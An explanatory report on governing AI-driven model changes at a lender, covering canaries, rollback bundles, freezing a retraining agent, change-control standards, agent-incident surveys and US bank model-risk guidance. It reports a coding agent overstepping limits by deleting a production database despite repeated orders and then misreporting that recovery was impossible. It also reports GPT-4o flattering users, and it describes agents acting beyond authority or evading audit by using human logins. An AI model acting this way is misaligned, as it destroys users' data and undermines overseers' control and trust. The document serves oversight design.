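A canary of this length cannot show whether version 15 picks worse borrowers, because defaults take too long to appear. If the lender counts a loan as in default after three months of arrears and the first payment is due after one month, the earliest default comes about four months after the loan is made. Many borrowers pay for some time before they get into difficulty, so the lender waits a year before using a loan for training.

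Defaults are also rare. On version 14's figures, 3% of approved borrowers default (36 of every 1,200). To detect a rise to 4% with the same significance and power, the lender needs about 3,130 canary loans. Making that many takes 52 days at 60 approvals a day, and the lender must then wait another year to see whether the last of them default, so it gets the result about 14 months after the canary began. Splitting applications evenly between the two models would shorten the lending period to nine days, but the lender would still have to wait the year.

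Google recommends that a canary last at least as long as one unit of work, such as encoding a video. For a loan, that would mean waiting until the borrower repays or defaults, and version 15 would be out of date by then. The lender therefore has to release the model on weaker evidence and watch for missed first payments, though these will not identify every bad borrower.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

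OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release for which early measures were misleading. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran what amounts to a canary release, giving the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

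Part of the trouble probably came from a reward OpenAI had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The live test used the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to catching the fault. A lender could make a similar mistake by judging its canary on how many customers accept their offers, because a model that lends too freely would do very well on that measure for months.

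By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The lender also needs a quick measure to use until a rollback is complete. It could hold version 15's refusals and send those applications to human underwriters.

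### Restoring the whole release bundle

A rollback to version 14 should restore its entire release bundle. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) requires this in its design for a drug-sales forecasting system. The design keeps each old model with the matching input definitions, calibration and data format, because the model file alone cannot reproduce the earlier service. The paper reports tests of parts of the forecasting on synthetic data but does not show the rollback working in a company.

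Suppose version 15's scores are two points lower than version 14's, so the lender releases it with a 6% cut-off to keep approvals at 1,200 a day. The release also changes how the lender prepares income data and routes applications. An operator then restores only version 14's model file.

| Part still set for version 15 | What happens when version 14 returns |
|---|---|
| Cut-off of 6% instead of 8% | Version 14 refuses another 240 people a day, and approvals fall to 960 |
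| Payslip reader extracts income after tax | Nearly everyone appears to earn less than version 14's formula expects |
| Container replaces a missing income with zero instead of the average | Applicants with a missing income are scored as if they earned nothing |
| Applicants with less than two years of credit history go to another model | Version 14 never scores some of the people it used to handle |

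None of these faults would stop the service or produce an error message. To detect them, the deployment service can load the old bundle beside the live one, check its digests and score a few hundred stored applications for which it already has version 14's decisions. It should switch traffic only if the decisions match.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost money in 2012 partly because it restored old software without restoring what the software depended on. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to the stock market. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. A technician missed one server, so it still had Power Peg.

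On 1 August, orders carrying the flag arrived for the first time. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but it no longer did, because Knight had moved the counting step in 2005 without retesting it. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so the old function started on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

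Knight had installed the code in stages from 27 July, but this did not help because the trading programme that used it had not yet opened. A canary can reveal a fault only if the cases that trigger it occur while the canary is running. For example, if version 15 mishandles applications from students, a canary in March may miss a fault that affects hundreds of people in September.

### Who may go back to version 14

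Under the lender's emergency rule, the operator on duty may restore version 14 before anyone approves the rollback. The operator should not have to prove what went wrong first. The model owner and the validator should also be able to order a rollback. The agent may raise an alarm, but it should not decide whether to roll back, because every switch between versions changes who gets a loan and a rollback could reverse a change that people had approved.

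Some rollbacks should happen without waiting for a person's approval. Uber automatically restores the last good version if errors, response times or processor use exceed set limits. The lender can use the same triggers and add others, such as a digest that does not match, a score outside the possible range, or a live decision that contradicts the score and the cut-off. A smaller change in the approval rate should alert the operator instead, since it might reflect a change in the applicants.

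After the full release, no applicants remain on version 14 to serve as a comparison group. Google warns that a before-and-after comparison confuses the effect of a release with other changes over time, such as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Version 14 should therefore keep scoring every application in the background, so that the lender can compare the two versions each day and know that version 14 still works if it needs to roll back.

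Alarms are useful only if they lead to action. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The SEC also found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* warns that SageMaker's automatic rollback works only if the user has set up alarms. In Hugging Face's SageMaker trial, the first endpoint the agent got running had no alarms.

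Automatic detection also misses faults. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) deliberately released 12 faulty skills to simulated robots. A program that monitored performance for drops caught nine. This was a small experiment in a different field, but it supports keeping a person on duty who is authorized to act on other signs, such as a series of complaints.

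### Keeping version 14 available

A fast rollback requires a running copy of the old version. AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting* explains that SageMaker returns all traffic to the old machines if an alarm goes off during the release, but shuts those machines down after a final waiting period. The lender's formula is small, so the lender can afford to keep version 14 running for at least the first 90 days.

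The lender should also store the complete bundle where no credential the agent can access can delete it, to avoid a loss like the one at PocketOS. If the supplier has withdrawn the old payslip reader, the lender has to test version 14 with the new reader.

Version 14 may also be a poor choice for rollback. Qin and colleagues point out that a restored skill may no longer suit an environment that has changed since its training. The lender trained version 15 because version 14 was losing accuracy, so going back is a temporary measure. The operator should set a date for reviewing the rollback, and underwriters may have to assess applicants in the groups that version 14 now scores inaccurately.

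### Freezing the agent

The drift alert that led the agent to train version 15 will still be active after the rollback. Unless someone intervenes, the agent may train a similar model that night and submit it. The agent can't release version 15 again because that version's approval has expired, and any rollback also ends the lender's advance plan. But the agent could still change a data query or a setting while people are investigating.

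The operator's rollback command should therefore suspend the agent's account, cancel its running jobs, stop scheduled retraining of the credit model and lock the alias once it points to version 14 again. The account should be suspended first so that the agent cannot interfere with the other steps. Blocking version 15's digest would not be enough, because a retrained copy would have a different digest. The lender should keep the agent's session records for the investigation, and lifting the freeze should require both the model owner and the validator.

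Telling an agent to stop does not guarantee a freeze, because the agent can ignore the instruction. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. SaaStr reports that he had told the agent to make no changes, including eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

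The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and, in a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which may refer to the same rollback started by hand. SaaStr's account refers to lying but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have produced a plausible answer without the facts. Either way, Lemkin could have lost the data by believing it. The lender's operator should follow written steps that people have tested, not rely on what the agent says can be recovered.

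Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company separated development databases from production ones. Replit says that for most apps the agent now reads production data through a copy it cannot change. Replit's saved checkpoints are also an example of a bundle. Each one contains the project's files, settings and database contents, along with the agent's conversation and memory. The conversation and memory matter at the lender too, because if the agent's notes still list the data query that spoiled version 15 as recommended, the agent may use it again once the freeze ends.

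No agent replaced a model in any of these three cases. People at OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, Knight's technicians installed trading software, and Replit's agent deleted a database. The cases show how recovery can fail, but not how often a company would need to reverse an agent's model change.

### Rehearsing the rollback

Every few months, the lender should practise the rollback in a test copy of the system, at an unannounced time. The person who would be on duty follows the written steps without the agent's help, while the agent is trying to promote a candidate. The lender measures the time from the alarm to the first correct decision by version 14. If this took 24 hours, as OpenAI's rollback did, another 2,000 applicants would receive decisions from the faulty model. During the canary stage, the operator can also rehearse live by moving the 5% back to version 14 for an hour.

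Rehearsals can also cause losses. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with artificial data. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that system without checking whether others could also send mistaken orders. The lender should finish each rehearsal by checking which bundle is live. After any failure, it should also check whether other systems could make similar errors.

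### Repairing decisions already made

A rollback does not undo version 15's decisions, so the lender has to repair them separately. Kazemzadeh and Naderi address the same problem for forecasts that planners have already used. In their design, a correction identifies the affected versions and the follow-up each one needs.

Suppose the lender discovers ten days after the full release that version 15 misread the incomes of self-employed applicants. It has used the model for 20,000 decisions, besides those in the canary. Its repair could run as follows:

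1. Hold any refusal letters that have not gone out and any loans that have not been paid.
2. Use the scoring log to list every application decided with version 15's bundle, including the canary cases.
3. Correct the misread incomes from the original documents, then score those applications again with version 14.
4. Pick out the decisions that change. At 50 new refusals and 30 new approvals a day, that would be about 500 refusals and 300 approvals.
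5. Have underwriters review these cases, starting with the refusals. Version 14 makes mistakes too, so a different answer does not prove that version 15 was wrong.
6. Write to the people wrongly refused, offer them a new decision, and correct any wrong information sent to credit agencies.
7. Honour the loans already paid out, and contact borrowers who may be unable to afford them.
8. Tell every team that used the scores, for instance to forecast losses or set credit limits.

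Where a new offer comes too late to help, the lender may have to consider compensation.

### Data and later models

The ten days also affect the lender's training data. Later models will learn nothing from the people version 15 wrongly refused, and the data on the borrowers it wrongly approved may contain the wrong incomes. Ten days is only about 1% of a 36-month training window, but the effect on self-employed applicants could be larger. A fault that lasted 90 days would affect about 8% of the window.

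This is easy to forget because the lender trains on loans that are at least a year old. Loans from December 2026 will first enter the training data in December 2027 and stay there until December 2030. By then, the people who handled the incident may have left. The lender should mark the affected records immediately and correct the incomes it can recover. It can keep the corrected loans but should compare models trained with and without them. Removing the whole period would also discard thousands of sound records.

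Other models may use the data much sooner. A fraud model retrained every week could have been trained on the misread incomes, and restoring version 14 of the credit model would not fix the fraud model. The digests and queries in the change log show which models used the affected records. The lender should retest each of them on clean data and withdraw any that fail. It should also remove the ten days' data from the gate's hidden test loans and from the alarms' baseline figures. Otherwise, a later candidate could pass by repeating version 15's mistakes.

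## General change-control and AI management standards

The lender does not have to invent all of these controls. Every year its auditors probably test how it changes software, and several published standards now cover the management of AI. Their value for version 15 depends on whether they require approval from someone independent of the change's maker, a record of the change, and a tested way to reverse it, and on whether they cover a maker that is not a person.

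### Change controls that auditors already test

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies must use and many private companies adopt voluntarily. Control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, "approve or disapprove" each proposed change of those types, document the decision and keep the records. Control CM-5 requires it to "define, document, approve, and enforce" restrictions on access for making changes.

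Organisations start from a baseline set of the catalogue's controls, which depends on how much harm a failure could do, and many of the stricter controls are optional. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* shows which controls apply to cloud services sold to the US government. CM-5 applies to Classes B, C and D, but CM-3 applies only to C and D, so a Class B service must restrict who can make changes but need not approve each one under CM-3. Only Class D services must use software that blocks a change until it is approved. Dual authorisation, which requires "two qualified individuals" to approve and implement a change, would suit the lender well but is not in the baseline for any of the three classes.

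ISO/IEC 27001:2022 is the international standard for managing information security, and outside auditors certify companies against it. Control 8.32 in its Annex A requires only that changes to information systems be "subject to change management procedures". The companion guide, ISO/IEC 27002, recommends authorisation, testing, records and fall-back procedures. Annex A also requires companies to separate conflicting duties, under control 5.3.

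A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, and business customers often ask for one. Criterion CC8.1 requires the company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures". The inclusion of data matters for the lender because its 8% cut-off might be stored in a database table. The guidance published with the criteria also discusses separation of duties, but companies don't have to follow every point of it.

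Companies listed in the United States must assess the controls behind their financial reports, including those over access to programs and data, program changes and computer operations. These rules cover only systems that affect the accounts, so the model is probably within scope if the lender uses version 15's scores to estimate future loan losses, but may fall outside if it uses them only to approve loans. Under US auditing standards, an auditor who has tested an automated calculation can sometimes rely on that test in later years, provided the calculation has not changed and the controls over changes work. If an agent retrains the model every month, the auditor cannot rely on an earlier year's test because the calculation has changed since then.

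Companies that follow several standards often use a crosswalk, a table matching the clauses of one standard to those of another, to reuse evidence. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* matches CM-5 with ISO's control 8.32 and with ISO controls on installing software and on access to source code. Matched clauses cover similar subjects but may have different requirements. A lender that restricted software installation and access to source code could still overlook the model file, because its engineers may not consider it software or source code.

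### Standards written for AI

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is an AI management system standard against which companies can be certified. It requires them to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. Annex A adds controls for documented validation, a deployment plan and event logs, though a company may omit any of these if it can justify doing so. The accompanying guidance suggests documenting a rollback plan. The standard does not require the person who approves a new model version to be independent of whoever developed it.

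Telukunta and colleagues criticise existing maturity models, including one based on ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, for measuring whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them. Similarly, a certificate can show that the lender has a validation procedure, but not that the procedure would have caught version 15's errors on self-employed applicants.

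The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework published in 2023, recommends involving independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers, in regular assessments. It also recommends an inventory of AI systems, a way to deactivate a system that behaves outside its intended use, and plans for recovery and change management after deployment. It has no specific provision for one AI system altering another.

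NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 for AI by writing overlays, which select controls and add guidance for a particular use. In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive models. In one of its two examples, which is close to the lender's situation, a company screens job applicants with a model that it updates after interviews and hires. The outline applies least privilege to AI agents as well as people. It advises companies to consider giving training pipelines and monitoring agents their own identities, with access only to specific datasets and model files. It also treats models and data pipelines as part of the system's controlled configuration and warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior".

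However, the outline only lists CM-3 and CM-5 among controls that NIST might add, and gives no guidance on applying them to models. The final overlays are due in 2027 if resources allow. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, still describes the overlays for agents as proposed use cases and shows no draft later than the January outline. The lender would need two overlays, one for predictive models and one for agents. NIST intends companies to combine them, but someone will still have to write the rule for an agent that changes a predictive model.

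Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends limiting the tools and data agents can use, making their identities traceable, monitoring them, having a way to take them offline, and requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Promoting version 15 would presumably count as high-stakes, so a person should approve it, but that person could be Anna, who set the agent to work. The framework also has no specific tests for a model that an agent has trained.

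### The answers side by side

The first row assumes the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, which is also the starting point for NIST's draft overlay.

| Standard | Independent approver | Record of the change | Tested way back | Maker that is not a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Approval required; the company decides which duties to separate | Required | Old configurations required, but no test of restoring one after a bad change | Covers processes acting for a user |
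| ISO/IEC 27001 | Separation of conflicting duties | In the guidance | Fall-back procedures in the guidance | Guidance covers non-human identities |
| SOC 2 | Approval required; separation in the guidance | Required | Recovery tests, mainly for outages and security incidents | Guidance covers software that needs access |
| US financial reporting controls | Auditors look for separate duties | Needed as audit evidence | No specific rule for models | No specific rule |
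| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not required | Technical documents and event logs | Rollback plan in the guidance | No specific rule |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Recommended for regular assessments | Recommended | Recovery plans recommended | No specific rule |
| NIST draft overlay | No addition to SP 800-53 | No addition yet | No addition | Applies least privilege to AI agents |
| Singapore's framework | Human approval, not necessarily independent | Recommended | A way to stop the agent, not to restore a model | Main subject |

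The older security standards cover non-human makers surprisingly well. SP 800-53 requires an organisation to identify each user and link that identity to "processes acting on behalf of those users". This covers the lender's agent, but it could also let the agent run under Anna's identity, which would make the log unreliable. The ISO guidance goes further and recommends separate approval and independent oversight for non-human identities.

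The standards are weakest on tested rollback. NIST requires organisations to have and test contingency plans for "a system disruption, compromise, or failure". But if version 15 answered every request on time while refusing the wrong people, the lender's operators might see no disruption and never use the plan. A company can therefore pass its recovery tests each year without ever practising a return to an earlier model version.

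### How version 15 could get past an audit

Even if the lender follows SP 800-53 and has an ISO certificate and a clean SOC 2 report, version 15 could go live without a proper review, depending on how the lender classifies its changes.

CM-3 lets the lender decide which types of change it controls. If its policy lists only software releases and new servers, staff may treat monthly retraining as a routine operation and open no change ticket. An auditor could then sample 25 of the year's 400 tickets and find an approval for every one, but even a larger sample would miss the twelve retrained models because they have no tickets. The auditor should use the scoring service's log to list every release bundle used to decide an application, then look for the approval of each one. SP 800-53 has an optional control for reviewing systems to find unauthorised changes, but none of FedRAMP's three baselines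 includes it.

If the lender treats the cut-off as business data, staff can change it without review. Credit staff might edit it on the same screen where they update a branch's opening hours. The published controls are broad enough to prevent this. SP 800-53 defines configuration settings to include parameters that affect a system's functionality, as the cut-off does, and SOC 2 covers changes to data. The lender's own policy should be equally broad and cover any value that can change a decision, wherever it is stored.

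An agent that uses an engineer's login also makes the audit test for separation of duties less reliable. Auditors commonly compare the name of the person who made a change with that of the person who approved it. Two different engineers' names would pass this test even if agents had used both logins.

The fourth gap is in the inventory. SP 800-53 requires a system's inventory to include "all components within the system", and the lender might list the credit model, the scoring service and the database. But the agent may run on an engineer's laptop or in a separate cloud workspace that is documented as part of another system. It can then alter the credit model without appearing in the credit system's inventory. The NIST framework recommends an inventory of AI systems, but this might list the agent without showing its connection to the model.

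For each model, the lender should therefore list every identity that can change the model file, its settings, its training query or its deployment pipeline. It should generate the list from the permission systems, because a list that staff maintain by hand will omit agents they forgot to register. Comparing each month's list with the previous one would also reveal agents whose access has gradually grown. Naming a person who is responsible for each component would help too, but FedRAMP requires that only in Class D.

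### The case for technology-neutral controls

The existing standards largely do not need special wording for agents. CM-3 applies to changes, whoever makes them, so it would cover version 15 if the lender applied it to its models. A rule written for today's coding agents might also be out of date within a year. These arguments are stronger for some clauses than for others.

General change control works best for agents when it restricts access. If the agent's account lacks permission to move the "champion" alias, the command is blocked whether a person or a language model sends it. NIST's explanation of CM-5 also refers to "qualified and authorized individuals" who initiate changes, which is harder to apply to an agent because a supplier could replace its language model between two training runs. A company could treat the agent's results on past data as its qualification and require new tests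 whenever its language model or harness changes.

The approval clause also applies no matter who or what makes the change, but its test is too narrow. CM-3 only requires reviewers to consider the effects on security and privacy. Version 15 could refuse thousands of good borrowers without affecting either. NIST's January outline would address this by extending the analysis to "model behavior and overall risk", including bias, drift and accuracy.

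CM-3's neutral wording is also a problem because it does not expressly require the approver to be a person. NIST's explanation mentions change advisory boards, but only as an example. A lender that let a second agent approve version 15 could argue that it had followed the control. Dual authorisation would rule this out because it requires two individuals who are accountable for the change. However, a company can omit dual authorisation and still meet its baseline.

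Separation of duties is harder to apply to agents. The SP 800-53 control covers the "duties of individuals", so a company could technically meet it even if one person's agent trained the model and another person's agent approved it. The lender still has to count Anna as a developer of any model her agent trains, and require the approver to review the evidence personally.

The record-keeping clauses apply to people and agents alike. SP 800-53 requires audit records to identify the individuals or other entities involved in an event. An entry showing that credit-retraining-agent registered a model on 9 November could meet that requirement while omitting the agent's instruction, the version of its language model and the two candidates that failed. An investigator could ask a human developer why she chose 36 months of data, but an agent's later explanation is poor evidence, so the lender has to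 record more while the agent works.

The argument needs little qualification when it comes to keeping old versions. SP 800-53 requires organisations to retain earlier configurations "to support rollback", and its explanation includes software, configuration files and documentation, which fits the lender's release bundle well. The company decides how many versions to keep. The lack of a test for restoring one matters just as much when a person made the change.

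Telukunta and colleagues object more broadly that release checks are no longer enough. They argue that certifying a conventional automation program also certified its behaviour, but an agent chooses its actions in response to inputs that no test suite can list in advance. This is a good reason not to approve the agent once and then trust whatever it produces. The objection applies less to testing version 15, a fixed file that gives the same score to the same inputs, regardless of what produced it.

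Too many changes could still make the review ineffective. CM-3 lets the company decide how often its change board meets and does not limit how many proposals the board may receive. If agents submit 30 candidates a week, a lender could approve them all at a weekly meeting without having time to consider them, and still have complete records.

### What companies report about their agents

These judgements assume that companies apply the controls to their models, and there is little evidence on whether they do. None of the 2026 surveys described here reports a question about agents training, altering or replacing a company's models. They covered misbehaviour by agents in general, and vendors sponsored at least three of them.

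The largest survey with a known sample size is one Harris Poll conducted for Dataiku, which sells software for building and governing AI. Wprost's *AI-Agent sprawl* reports that the pollsters questioned 685 chief information officers in eight countries in July. According to Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*, they asked about agents that had "violated business intent, policy or expectations while still operating within" their technical parameters. Across the eight countries, 48% said they had caught such an incident before it had any impact, and another 31% reported an impact.

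The wording is relevant to the lender because an agent with edit rights over the registry would be operating within its technical parameters if it promoted version 15. But the question is also very broad, since an agent that sent a customer a badly worded email might count as violating expectations. Cawley (2026) reported the British result under the headline *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, which is considerably stronger than the question.

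The results also vary by country. In Britain, 53% reported an actual impact, compared with 18% in the United Arab Emirates, where companies ran the most agents. If the sample was split evenly, each country had only about 85 respondents, but a difference of 35 points is still too large to be due to chance. Companies in the Emirates may be better at catching problems, or respondents in the two countries may have understood "impact" differently.

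Only 10% of all respondents could reliably identify and contain a problem agent across their systems within one or two hours. At the lender, containing an agent within two hours would limit the harm from a bad promotion, but a two-day delay could affect 4,000 applicants. Wprost reports that only 49% of companies in Britain could reconstruct what an offending agent had done. Across all eight countries, 81% of respondents lacked full oversight of agents built outside official company systems, which suggests that the lender's inventory problem is common.

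ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a Salt Labs survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals. Salt Labs is part of a company that sells security software. In the survey, 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected at least one action by an agent in the past 12 months that was not "intended, expected, or authorized". More than four in ten of this group, or about a fifth of the whole sample, said an agent had modified or deleted data. Of the surveys, this result is the closest to the lender's case, since a model file and a cut-off are both stored data. But the answers do not distinguish changes to models from changes to customer records, or confirmed incidents from suspected ones.

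Only 12.5% of the Salt Labs respondents could consistently trace an agent's work from the first instruction to the outcome, and 17.5% could stop a misbehaving agent automatically. ITPro also reports an earlier survey for Aembit, which sells access controls for software and agents. In that survey, 68% of organisations could not accurately tell an agent's activity from a person's, and just over half said agents at least occasionally inherited access meant for people or other systems. If those answers are representative, many companies could not reliably check separation of duties by comparing names in a log.

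Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a similar survey by the research firm EMA. Its 65% figure, which counts incidents with and without impact, is between Salt Labs' 49.8% and Dataiku's 79%. The three surveys used different definitions and sampled different groups, so they don't give a common rate.

Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 companies' agent deployments from public information. All 35 fell into the lowest band of the paper's own maturity scale. But companies seldom publish their internal approval rules, so some of the low scores may reflect missing information.

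A survey could ask directly whether an agent had trained, altered or replaced a live model in the past year, and whether someone other than the agent's user had approved the change. It should also offer "we cannot tell" as an answer, because many companies struggle to distinguish their agents from their staff.

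## Bank supervision and the EU AI Act

If the lender is a bank, it also answers to supervisors, who were examining credit models long before coding agents existed. They use the term model risk management for listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models a bank relies on. US supervisors set out their expectations in non-binding guidance, while the EU regulates credit scoring by law, with fines for breaches.

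### The US guidance of April 2026

The main US guidance used to be SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Two of its recommendations would have suited version 15 well. The letter said that banks should validate material changes to models, and it called for controls over a model's code so that the code "cannot be altered except by approved parties" and auditors can check every change.

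On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that letter with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance has no direct counterpart to either sentence and does not discuss version control, who may alter a live model, or how to restore an earlier one.

SR 26-2 says that validation generally takes place before a model's first use, with timing that depends partly on how often and how extensively the model changes. In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if it explains the limitations to those affected and considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Monitoring should show whether the model still performs as expected when clients, products or markets change. If it doesn't, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating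 or redeveloping it. The drift alert that led to version 15 is an example of such a monitoring result, and retraining is one of the expected responses. But SR 26-2 doesn't make clear whether deploying a retrained model counts as a first use that needs its own validation.

The guidance describes a model inventory as common industry practice. An effective inventory covers models in use and under development, with enough information to understand their risks, but the guidance specifies no required fields, such as version numbers. It also describes identifying the people responsible for development, validation and monitoring as sound practice.

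The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the old guidance, SR 11-7, with the new guidance, SR 26-2. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no interval. SR 11-7 also discussed validators' independence at length and suggested linking their pay to the quality of their work. SR 26-2 calls only for validators to be independent enough to remain objective.

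SR 26-2 also says that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says instead that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. If the lender released version 15 without validation and the model broke fair-lending law, an examiner could act on the violation and would probably ask about the missing validation.

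The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The lender is probably smaller. If it makes 1,200 loans of $10,000 every day and borrowers repay them evenly over three years, it will have about $6.6 billion outstanding. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex enough to create significant risk. A lender that decides 2,000 applications a day by formula might meet that condition, but the guidance doesn't include a test for it.

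The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, which was written for the kind of model the lender uses.

### A covered model trained by an excluded agent

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Version 15 turns twenty facts about an applicant into a probability of default, so it fits unless the lender argues that its formula is too simple to be "complex". A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers the credit model but not the coding agent that trained it.

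The definition depends on what a model does, so version 15 is not exempt from validation just because an agent trained it. Validation under the guidance also covers data selection and key modelling choices. A validator can therefore question the agent's choice of a 36-month window, even though the guidance does not cover the agent itself.

The agent is still subject to supervision despite the exclusion. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell interprets this to mean that general risk management expectations still apply to such tools. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), objects that bankers must resolve many of the concerns about agentic AI themselves.

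The guidance excludes agentic systems but does not define "agentic", so it is unclear where an excluded system ends. If an agent retrains and promotes the credit model every month without human involvement, the lender could argue that the agent and the model form one agentic system, which would take the credit model out of scope. The text does not expressly rule out this argument, but a supervisor would have good reason to reject it, since it would let a bank escape the guidance by removing people from the process.

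The guidance also leaves open whether a second agent could validate version 15. It says that effective challenge comes from experts with enough independence and standing in the organisation to bring about change. An agent might find the faults, but it seems unlikely to have that standing.

The table applies the guidance to the six kinds of change an agent might make. Its entries are interpretations, because the agencies have not published such examples.

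| Change by the agent | Likely treatment under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| Retrain the scoring formula | Covered, but the need for a new validation is unclear |
| Replace it with another type of statistical model | Covered, with validation generally expected before first use |
| Lower the cut-off from 8% to 6% | The cut-off is a fixed rule, not a model, but it is part of how the lender uses one |
| Edit the payslip reader's instructions | The reader is generative and therefore excluded, but the quality of its income figures affects the credit model's risk |
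| Send more applicants to the second credit model | The routing rule is not a model, but wider use of the second model may need further analysis |
| Update the serving container | Not mentioned, though monitoring might detect the effect |

Moving the cut-off would change three times as many decisions as version 15, but the guidance covers it less clearly than retraining.

### The OCC's framework for agents

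In April, the OCC said that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have published it by the end of November. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports a separate request by the FDIC alone about IT examinations, which asks how examiners can tell controlled experiments with new technology from unsafe adoption.

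The OCC announced a framework for its own examiners on 4 November in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). In a footnote to the framework, the OCC (2026) says that the April principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic ones. If the lender is a national bank, its examiner would therefore use the April principles for version 15 and the new framework for the agent that trained it.

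The framework does not create new duties. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, but the law firm sees it as a guide to what examiners may ask. Steptoe also reports the OCC's view that validating a system once may not be enough if model updates, new prompts or changes by a supplier alter its behaviour. The lender's agent could change in all three ways between version 15 and version 16.

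Another law firm, Mayer Brown, quotes the framework in more detail. Its *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) says that a bank may document what an agent is allowed to do in testable terms. Examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. If an agent that was only allowed to propose candidates moved the "champion" alias to version 15, the lender could not excuse the promotion by showing that version 15 was more accurate.

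According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests, but does not require, that a bank assign authority to approve a system at important points in its life and reassess its risk after material changes. For more consequential uses, it suggests testing how the bank would detect a failure, suspend the system and recover. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also lists procedures for reversing an agent's harmful actions and records good enough to reconstruct its significant ones. The lender's own controls for version 15 are close to these suggestions.

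Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top risk tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting in the next, "high". A retraining agent fits neither example well, because it never decides an application but can change the model that decides 2,000 a day. The OCC bases the tiers more on consequences and autonomy than on technical sophistication, so the agent's permissions should matter most. An agent that can promote version 15 belongs in the top tier, while one that can only submit candidates could reasonably go lower. Steptoe similarly says that an agent's risk can change when its authority changes, even if its underlying model stays the same.

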